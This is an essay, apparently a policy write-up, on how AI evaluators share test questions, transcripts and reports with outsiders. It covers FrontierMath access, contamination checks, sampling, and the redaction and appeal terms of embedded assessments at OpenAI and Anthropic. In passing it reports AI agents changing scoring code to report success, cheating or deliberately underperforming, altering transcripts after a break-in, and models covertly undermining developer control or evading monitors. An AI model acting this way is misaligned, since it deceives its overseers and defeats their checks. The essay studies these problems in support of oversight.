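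Canary strings are easy to add, but few test authors use them. *Excess Separability* notes that BIG-bench has one, while other widely used tests (ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU) don't. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes also using them during a test. The evaluator hides random values in parts of the system that an honest agent has no reason to open. If the agent repeats one, the evaluator knows not to trust its score.

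Unlike a paper, a private test can be exposed through use, because an evaluator testing a closed model normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers. The developer may promise not to keep them, but the evaluator can't easily check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers for data security. It could do this only because DeepSeek had published the weights.

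Rotation can be partly automated. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) gives the example of AntiLeakBench, which builds questions from facts that became available after a model's training data ends. The model can't have memorised the answers, but an agent with web access could still look them up.

*Excess Separability* offers the proposal closest to the request-a-copy button. It suggests that a test's author set aside some randomly chosen questions and release them separately, or on request to people who agree not to redistribute them. A researcher could then compare a model's scores on the public and reserved questions. Random selection should make the two groups about equally hard, so a much better score on the public questions would suggest contamination. The reserve stays useful only while recipients honor that agreement and developers who receive the questions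 during testing don't train on them.

### Who has the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch announced it in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed that it scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time.

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to discuss the problems even by email. Many people had assumed only Epoch would have the questions and answers.

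In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to the questions and solutions, except for 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the o3 announcement.

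Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu added in the LessWrong discussion that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would be reassuring, because outsiders might not be able to check it and developers can train on test data without noticing. Other commenters pointed out that a company could honor such a promise and still benefit, by running the test on many experimental models and keeping whichever changes raised the score.

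OpenAI got less access to later sets of problems. The original set became Tiers 1–3, and Epoch added a harder Tier 4 in 2025. The table shows how the problems were divided before a revision in June 2026, and excludes 12 problems that Epoch had made public.

| Problems | What OpenAI had | What Epoch held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290) | All the questions and 237 solutions | 53 solutions |
| Tier 4 (48) | 28 questions with their solutions | 20 questions with their solutions |

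The held-back problems allow a rough check for contamination. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-back ones. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those held back. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 held back.

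The Tier 4 results are reassuring, since training on the problems should produce the opposite pattern. But they aren't conclusive, because the held-back problems may be easier. In Tiers 1–3, holding back solutions offers less protection as models improve, since OpenAI has the questions and could use its own models to work out the answers. And Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so even the Tier 4 questions Epoch had held back passed through OpenAI's servers.

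The problems also contained many mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch released a new version on 12 June, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share with errors at 42%. All scores rose, though Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that the ranking of models stayed similar. Secrecy may have let the mistakes last longer, because few mathematicians could see the problems and report errors.

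OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of that test, but Epoch has changed the arrangement for newer tests. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved problems, launched in July 2026, that Epoch alone owns. Epoch sells anyone access to the programs that check proposed solutions, though OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. In September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced 68 more unsolved problems, for which models must write proofs that a computer can check. Tests made of unsolved problems have no answers to leak at first, but each problem stops being useful once someone publishes a solution.

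### What a sample of 100 questions can show

*Best Practice*, a guide from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible. It also says that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination. A holder of evaluation data can let an outsider inspect a random sample of items and keep the rest private.

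Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. An outsider checks 100 chosen at random and finds that 10 have the wrong official answer. The best estimate of the whole test's error rate is 10%. The standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100), or 3 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 6 points. The test therefore probably has between 40 and 160 wrong answers, and the outsider can estimate this without seeing the other 900 questions. Checking 400 questions would reduce the margin to a little over 2 points, but the holder would have to reveal 40% of the test.

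The calculation fails if the holder picks the questions, because it could choose those it has already checked. To prevent this, the holder could number the questions and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each, a code that would no longer match if anyone changed the question. A public lottery draw could then decide which questions the outsider sees. The holder should mix secret random text into each fingerprint, or someone could confirm a guessed question by computing its fingerprint.

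Epoch used a sample of this size when technical errors interrupted its test of DeepSeek-V3.2. It took 100 random problems from Tiers 1–3, retried them until they all finished, and reported a larger margin of error.

A sample can't identify the mistakes among the other 900 questions, though it suggests there are about 90. It also can't prove that a test has no mistakes. If the outsider had found none in 100, the whole test could still plausibly contain up to 28. Samples are especially bad at finding problems that involve two questions. If the test contained 50 pairs of duplicates, the sample would have only about a 39% chance of including both halves of even one pair.

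The outsider also couldn't tell whether correcting the answers would change which model came first. That depends on what each model answered, and a 10% error rate could affect every model equally or one much more than the others. The sample wouldn't show whether a developer had trained on the test either. The estimate covers only mistakes the checker can recognise, and a checker without the right specialism might miss most of the mistakes in very hard mathematics.

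### Scoring code

Scoring code can be wrong even when the official answers are right. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a scoring bug in a METR test that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also cites agents that exploited bugs in scoring code or changed the code so that it reported success.

Holders have reason to be cautious about sharing a checking program, because code that helps an honest researcher find a bug could also help a developer train a model to exploit it. The holder can often send the program without the answers. If it can't, the researcher can submit test cases for the holder to run. Epoch offers something similar for its unsolved problems. People can email a proposed solution, and Epoch will try to run the checking program on it promptly. A researcher who suspects a bug could submit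 several deliberately wrong solutions and see whether the program accepts any.

### Transcripts

Transcripts can reveal mistakes in a test that aren't obvious from its questions or scores. Kirgis and colleagues examined records of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, in which an AI agent deals with simulated airline customers. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones, then used AI models to review the transcripts and checked the results by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading.

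When Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the average rate at which agents succeeded in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Their method was better at finding faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them, because they began with tasks that agents failed. Even so, anyone who relied on the original scores would have seriously underestimated these agents.

The UK AI Security Institute found problems in its own tests in the same way. Its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faulty tool use, either of which can make a score too low.

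Kirgis and colleagues want developers and test authors to release transcripts by default, with redaction and restricted access where necessary. Some evaluators already release some of their transcripts. METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of 10,919 transcripts, many of which show agents cheating or deliberately underperforming. METR published 7,179 of them and held back the rest because they came from tasks that weren't already public, and because it wanted some unseen material for later tests. Researchers who think they would benefit from the full set can email METR.

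That invitation is much like a request-a-copy button. METR lists the whole collection, publishes what it can and considers individual requests for the rest. It doesn't say how many people have asked or how many received the data. The public part has about two-thirds of the transcripts but only 42% of the tasks, so a researcher who needs a variety of tasks would have good reason to request the rest.

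Anyone who receives transcripts should also ask what the holder changed. METR told some models to underperform, then used another model to delete mentions of that instruction from their reasoning. This made the examples more realistic, and METR disclosed it, but someone who didn't know about the deletions could draw the wrong conclusions. A model may also tamper with the transcripts. Angulo and colleagues say investigators found altered transcripts after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In such a case, the researcher also needs independent records of network activity.

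Transcripts of real use contain personal data because customers paste in emails, medical questions and their employers' code. Removing names may not be enough if the rest of a conversation identifies someone. But such transcripts show behavior that tests can't, because agents have less reason to suspect a test during normal work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions, to study how often agents misbehave in that setting.

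Samples have the same limits here as they do for test questions. If four transcripts out of 40,000 show a model sabotaging its work, a random sample of 2,000 has about a 19% chance of including any of them. A researcher who wants to find rare behaviour should ask the holder to search the whole collection with an agreed method, then read the transcripts the search finds and a random selection of the rest.

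### Reproducing a published score

Aggregate results are the safest evaluation data to share, but outsiders can do little with a percentage alone. Epoch's results on FrontierMath differed from those OpenAI reported for its own models. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, given the models more computing time or tested them on a different set of problems. The set available in November 2024 had 180 problems, while Epoch later used 290. Without details of how OpenAI ran its tests, nobody outside the company could tell how much each difference mattered.

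Such details are often missing. Angulo and colleagues had two outside reviewers check documents about AI evaluations for them and found that only 13% stated how much effort the testers had put into getting the model's best performance. None addressed all five routes of contamination. The reviewers often disagreed about how to apply the criteria, so the exact figures are uncertain.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other obstacles, including confidentiality agreements and AI systems that change after a study ends. It also cites evidence that only about a third of reanalyses closely match the original estimates. That figure isn't specific to AI evaluations, but it suggests that sharing data won't always resolve disagreements about the results.

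Partial sharing can still allow useful checks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of AI coding agents, comes with the code the agents wrote in two of its three studies, a row of results for every run, and the reason for each verdict on whether an agent broke the rules. It leaves out 43 gigabytes of logs and stored system files. Readers can recalculate the scores and dispute the verdicts, but they can't search the full logs for cheating that the original reviewers missed. It would make sense to request those logs individually.

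*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting results in which evaluators who can't publish everything state what they offer instead, such as a representative sample or controlled access, and what limits remain. An evaluator could add this to a report in a few sentences, and readers would know what to request.

### The evaluator as author

An evaluator under a developer's confidentiality terms is like an author under embargo, because each has a text that another organisation won't let them share freely. But an embargo normally ends on a known date, and Epoch disclosed no date after which it could share OpenAI's problems freely. Epoch also needs OpenAI's permission to show even one problem to one mathematician, while an author can often send a single copy without asking the publisher. Epoch couldn't at first name the company that had paid for its test, while an author can say who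 published the paper.

Developers have more influence over evaluators than publishers have over authors. An author can take the next paper to another journal, but only OpenAI can give an evaluator early access to OpenAI's next model. An evaluator who doesn't want to annoy the company may therefore refuse a reasonable request for data, or not ask for permission to share it.

These terms vary a lot. When xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4, Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full control over what it published. METR could decide for itself how to share its collection of transcripts. An evaluator with this much control is more like an author who has kept the rights to a paper.

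Evaluators who can't keep the rights could at least negotiate a date when the questions become public. A developer might agree to one year after a new version replaces the test, when contamination no longer matters much. Questions that contain dangerous biological details would need an exception, because those details remain dangerous after the test is out of date.

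## Handling refusals, redactions and disputes

A reader whose request through the request-a-copy button fails cannot appeal the author's decision to the repository, but can try a co-author or a library that subscribes to the journal. The author has no say over what the reader later writes, so someone who receives a paper can publish a hostile review of it without showing the author a draft.

An AI scheme needs rules for both refusals and redactions. If a developer refuses a researcher, the researcher usually has nowhere else to go. A developer that opens its internal systems will want to check the researcher's report for secrets before publication, which also gives it a chance to remove criticism. Without any right to check, it would probably give much less access. Researchers therefore have to accept some power to redact in exchange for access, and the difficulty is limiting that power.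 Evaluators negotiated several versions of these limits with OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026.

### What OpenAI's testers agreed to in 2025

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers could use their results for research, but needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI reviewed drafts for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. An accuracy check can improve a report, because the company's engineers will notice if a tester has misunderstood how a model was set up. But when the two sides disagree about what a result means, a company can withhold approval until the tester gives way.

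The contracts treated both the tester's own work and the contract terms as OpenAI's confidential information. Testers therefore couldn't freely tell readers what they had agreed to, although OpenAI partly remedied this by publishing excerpts from the contracts. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Another defines unreleased models to include "versions and snapshots", so a finding about an early checkpoint could stay confidential after the finished model's release.

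OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, and some declined. It said that no payment ever depended on the results.

### The four pilots at OpenAI

The embedded assessments OpenAI announced in November 2026 give outsiders much more to look at. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions, as Mowshowitz quotes them, and on Transluce's announcement.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will open |
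|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints; relevant training data and test results; records of changes to training; monitoring systems and what they flagged; some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that existing tests missed | Checkpoints from that run; transcripts from its training and evaluations; monitoring records |
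| Transluce (six weeks) | Whether OpenAI's alignment evaluations detect problems such as deception and manipulation | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning; selected evaluations; transcripts; documents that argue the models are safe |
| Goodfire | How to monitor, debug and align training runs | Models' internals, which Goodfire will analyse on its own platform |

METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

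Goodfire's work differs in purpose from the rest because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a possible buyer is still an unusual subject for an independent assessment.

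OpenAI's protocols for the programme cover the scope of the work, disputes, statements from employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Transluce and Apollo have explained in some detail how these protocols affect them.

### Transluce's terms

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee working on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a temporary workspace. These terms are not unusual for work inside a company, but OpenAI could misuse the screening to keep out a known critic. A short written reason for each rejection would make that harder.

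The most useful term is that Transluce will publish which of its requests for more access OpenAI approved or declined during the pilot, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

Suppose Transluce suspects that one of OpenAI's tests misses lies a model tells late in long conversations. It asks for 500 long transcripts, and OpenAI declines. If the report must disclose refusals, readers would learn that OpenAI declined and that Transluce couldn't settle the question for long conversations. Without that requirement, the report might cover only short conversations, and few readers would notice the gap.

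If Transluce disagrees with a decision, it first raises it with its contact at OpenAI. It can then turn to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and has an independent oversight role. Transluce can also go straight to the committee if the usual steps fail. The committee will receive the unredacted findings, so its members can see what OpenAI removed.

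This is a proper appeal, which readers who use the request-a-copy button don't have. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and Transluce's published terms set no deadline for it or anyone else. If the contact, the executives and the committee each took a week, a single dispute would take half of the six-week pilot.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. First, OpenAI sees the report before release and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose if this meaningfully affected its conclusions. The second, stricter restriction is that Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, though it will have access to at least one.

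For example, suppose a released model deceives its users in 1% of Transluce's tests and an internal-only model does so in 6%. The committee would see both figures, but the public would see only the 1%. Even if Transluce said that something important was missing, readers couldn't tell whether the missing result was better or worse than the published one.

Results for an unreleased model could show competitors what it will be able to do, which is a good reason for OpenAI to withhold capability scores until release. It is a weaker reason to withhold a rate of deception, which would help a rival little. The restriction also applies to the models about which the public has the least other evidence.

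Transluce's announcement leaves open whether its public list of requests can mention an internal-only model. If it can't, OpenAI's refusals would be hardest to see for internal-only models, where they matter most. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which would be a good time to settle this question.

### Apollo's terms and statements from employees

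Apollo plans two public reports. One will cover whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, and the other will cover evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect such behaviour. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

In the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. The paper calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the pilot.

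A separate rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in October. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It has to confirm it independently, perhaps from the system's records, or get OpenAI to formally attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

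The rule has some merit, because the engineer might have the wrong week or be repeating a rumour. But it gives the company control over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way. If the records are gone, OpenAI can prevent publication of a true statement by declining to confirm it, and readers will learn only that Apollo asked for an attestation and didn't get one.

NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore couldn't raise a serious concern with them without the company knowing. After the dismissals of October 2026, some employees would probably rather stay quiet. It would help a great deal to make an exception for suspected safety problems, so that employees could report them to the assessors in confidence and the assessors could pass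 them to the Safety and Security Committee without naming anyone.

### METR at Anthropic

METR had already assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development, so its reports show what happens when a company exercises a broad right to redact. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

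METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but it did see performance data for unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Both estimates are very uncertain. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark results, METR put progress at 1.9 times its earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

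Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR could still publish those conclusions in general terms. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR used these rights to include a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

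METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the redactions more harmful. A reader who trusts METR loses little by accepting its summary of clear evidence, but other experts might have interpreted this evidence differently if they had been able to see it.

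In a second report, METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the private version also contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

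METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public statement's "less than two", which was accurate but gave readers the wrong impression of how close the figure was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have redacted the non-public information behind this criticism, yet METR was able to publish it. A broad right to redact therefore doesn't always lead to a flattering report. But Anthropic chose to show restraint, and another company might redact more under the same terms.

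### The dispute over Apollo's access

In September, Altman promised employee-like access, which Apollo Research considered necessary. At the end of that month, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations might "not amount to much" without the right access and resources. When OpenAI announced the pilots, it presented them as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise.

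Critics thought the company was backing away from its September promise. Besides the limits on talking to staff, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale complained to NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

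OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations. Starting with a limited pilot is reasonable, and the terms are better than those of 2025, but they are still not what Altman promised.

In early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had earlier judged the pilot's terms below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

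Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, responded by calling Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking. In a memo supporting Apollo, Nightingale argued that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced, and too little to assess the claims in question.

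Apollo's assignment was to assess four claims:

- training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' control
- strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it

If Meinke's description is accurate, Nightingale is right. Evidence about one part of one model's training couldn't fully establish even the claim about training, and it would have little relevance to what models do in internal use. But OpenAI had planned the assessment in two stages, and Chen's reference to "initial access" suggests that more access could follow. The talks were continuing as of 5 December.

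The public can't tell who is right because the original promise was vague. OpenAI offered "selected" models and "relevant" training data without saying who would choose them. A list of named checkpoints, datasets and monitoring records, with a date beside each, would have let anyone compare what OpenAI promised with what Apollo received.

Chen's objection also raises the question of when an assessor should make a disagreement public. Negotiations are easier in private, and a company may become less generous if each disagreement appears on social media. But an assessor with four months can't wait until the final month to report that it lacks what it needs. A fair rule would let the assessor describe the disagreement publicly after giving the company a few days' notice, and would bar the company from cutting access in response. The EU's Code of Practice already forbids retaliation against evaluators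 for publishing their findings, and assessors who complain about access should have the same protection.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Evaluators had already proposed a standard for embedded evaluations, though OpenAI was right that the industry had not agreed on one. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, appeared two months before the pilots. It asks companies to rely on evaluators that keep full editorial control, and not to own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings. It also asks companies to admit several organisations and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

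The Forum has a broader standard for outside evaluations of AI, AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare their terms without piecing them together from blog posts. The table below compares some of these terms for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Term | OpenAI's 2025 contracts | OpenAI's 2026 pilots | METR at Anthropic |
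|---|---|---|---|
| Company's power over the report | Written approval | Redaction | Redaction |
| Grounds for changes | Confidentiality and factual accuracy | Confidential or non-public information; for Apollo, not merely an unfavourable finding | Any non-public information |
| Unreleased models | Outputs are confidential | Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | METR published general conclusions based partly on data about them |
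| Can the evaluator describe its terms? | Terms are confidential | Apollo and Transluce can | METR can disclose redactions and their effect |
| Payment | Offered, and never dependent on results | Transluce takes none | None |

A right to redact real secrets is arguably compatible with full editorial control, because the evaluator still decides what to conclude. Transluce's ban on results about internal-only models is hard to reconcile with that control, because it removes a whole subject from the report.

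AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities they find (requirement 5.4). Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability is a clearly defined weakness that attackers could soon exploit and that developers can feasibly fix, such as a jailbreak that works on almost any request. Transluce generally warns the developer about security vulnerabilities before publishing. Most of what it finds is behavioural, such as a model's unreliability or its effects on users' wellbeing.

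The distinction is useful for redactions too. If a company can fix a problem, the evaluator can delay publishing it until the fix is in place, so the company doesn't need to delete it from the record.

### Five rules for an access scheme

The arrangements of 2026 already contain parts of a workable procedure, though none of them has all of it.

| Rule | What already exists | What to add |
|---|---|---|
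| Written reasons | Anthropic gave a general reason for its redactions | A brief reason for each refusal and each redaction |
| Public request log | Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's decisions | Entries that appear while the work is under way |
| No redaction for embarrassment | Apollo's terms with OpenAI | Someone other than the company to apply the test |
| Reviewer outside the product team | Transluce can appeal to the Safety and Security Committee | A reviewer outside the company |
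| Deadline | OpenAI's protocols include publication periods | Time limits for access decisions and appeals |

Embarrassment is the hardest of these to define, because a company will seldom give it as a reason. One test is whether the company would have removed the same kind of detail from a favourable finding. Suppose assessors plant 100 acts of sabotage, the company's monitor misses 30, and the company asks them to delete the figure on security grounds. If the company had willingly announced a 3% miss rate for last year's monitor, then miss rates in general aren't secret.

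The company can reasonably reply, however, that bad results can be more dangerous to publish as well as more embarrassing. An attacker who learns that the monitor misses 3% of sabotage will expect to fail, probably correctly, while one who learns that it misses 30% will see that sabotage is worth trying. Similarly, the evidence that Anthropic's research had sped up may have been alarming to the public and valuable to competitors for the same reason. A reviewer therefore has to ask what harm publication would cause and whether a smaller change would prevent it. Here the assessors could publish the 30% figure after the company had repaired the monitor, or immediately report that the monitor missed "a substantial share" and give the exact figure later.

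The reviewer should read the full and redacted versions side by side. Each redaction might look justified on its own, even if together they remove all the evidence on one side of an argument. METR found the problem with "not yet by a factor of 2" by making this kind of comparison.

A reviewer from outside the product team is less likely to be influenced by an upcoming launch. An independent auditor who has access to the company's systems and didn't advise on the original decision would be a better choice than a board committee, whose members have a duty to the company.

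If the company misses the deadline for reviewing a finished report, the evaluator could publish on the due date with the disputed passages blacked out. Those passages would stay secret until the reviewer ruled on them, but the company couldn't delay the rest of the report by reviewing it slowly. This would also make regular reporting easier. GovAI recommends that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter, which would be impossible if each one spent four months in review.

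### A sample log entry

In this invented example, the developer has granted only part of the university team's request for transcripts of Model 2026-14.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | No. 2027-031, received 11 January 2027 |
| From | University team of three |
| Item | 2,000 random transcripts from the sabotage evaluation of Model 2026-14, with the model's reasoning |
| Purpose | To find out whether the model behaved differently when it noticed a test |
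| First decision | 22 January: granted without the reasoning |
| Company's reason | Competitors could use the reasoning to train their own models |
| Applicant's reply | 25 January: appealed, because the study depends on what the model noticed |
| Review | 3 February: outside reviewer allowed the team to read the reasoning on the company's premises |
| Reviewer's reason | The team had agreed to take no copies, so the risk was small |
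| Access began | 8 February, 28 days after the request |
| Report | Published 14 May 2027 |
| Redactions | One: the name of a monitoring tool (security). The team says this did not affect its conclusions |

The company should publish the register entry for a request when the request arrives and update it at each step. For sensitive items, it could give a register number instead of a description, and it could withhold the names of applicants who fear harassment.

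The totals in a log of this kind can mislead readers. An organisation could make a company look secretive by requesting things it knew it wouldn't get, and a company could raise its approval rate by inviting requests for harmless documents. Readers should therefore pay more attention to what the company refused and why than to the totals. The applicant's reply helps because it shows whether the missing item mattered.

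A 28-day wait would be tolerable for a year-long university project, but it would take up two-thirds of a pilot like Transluce's. An embedded team would need decisions on ordinary requests within about two working days and on appeals within five. A company could meet those deadlines more easily if it agreed on the list of likely items before the team arrived.
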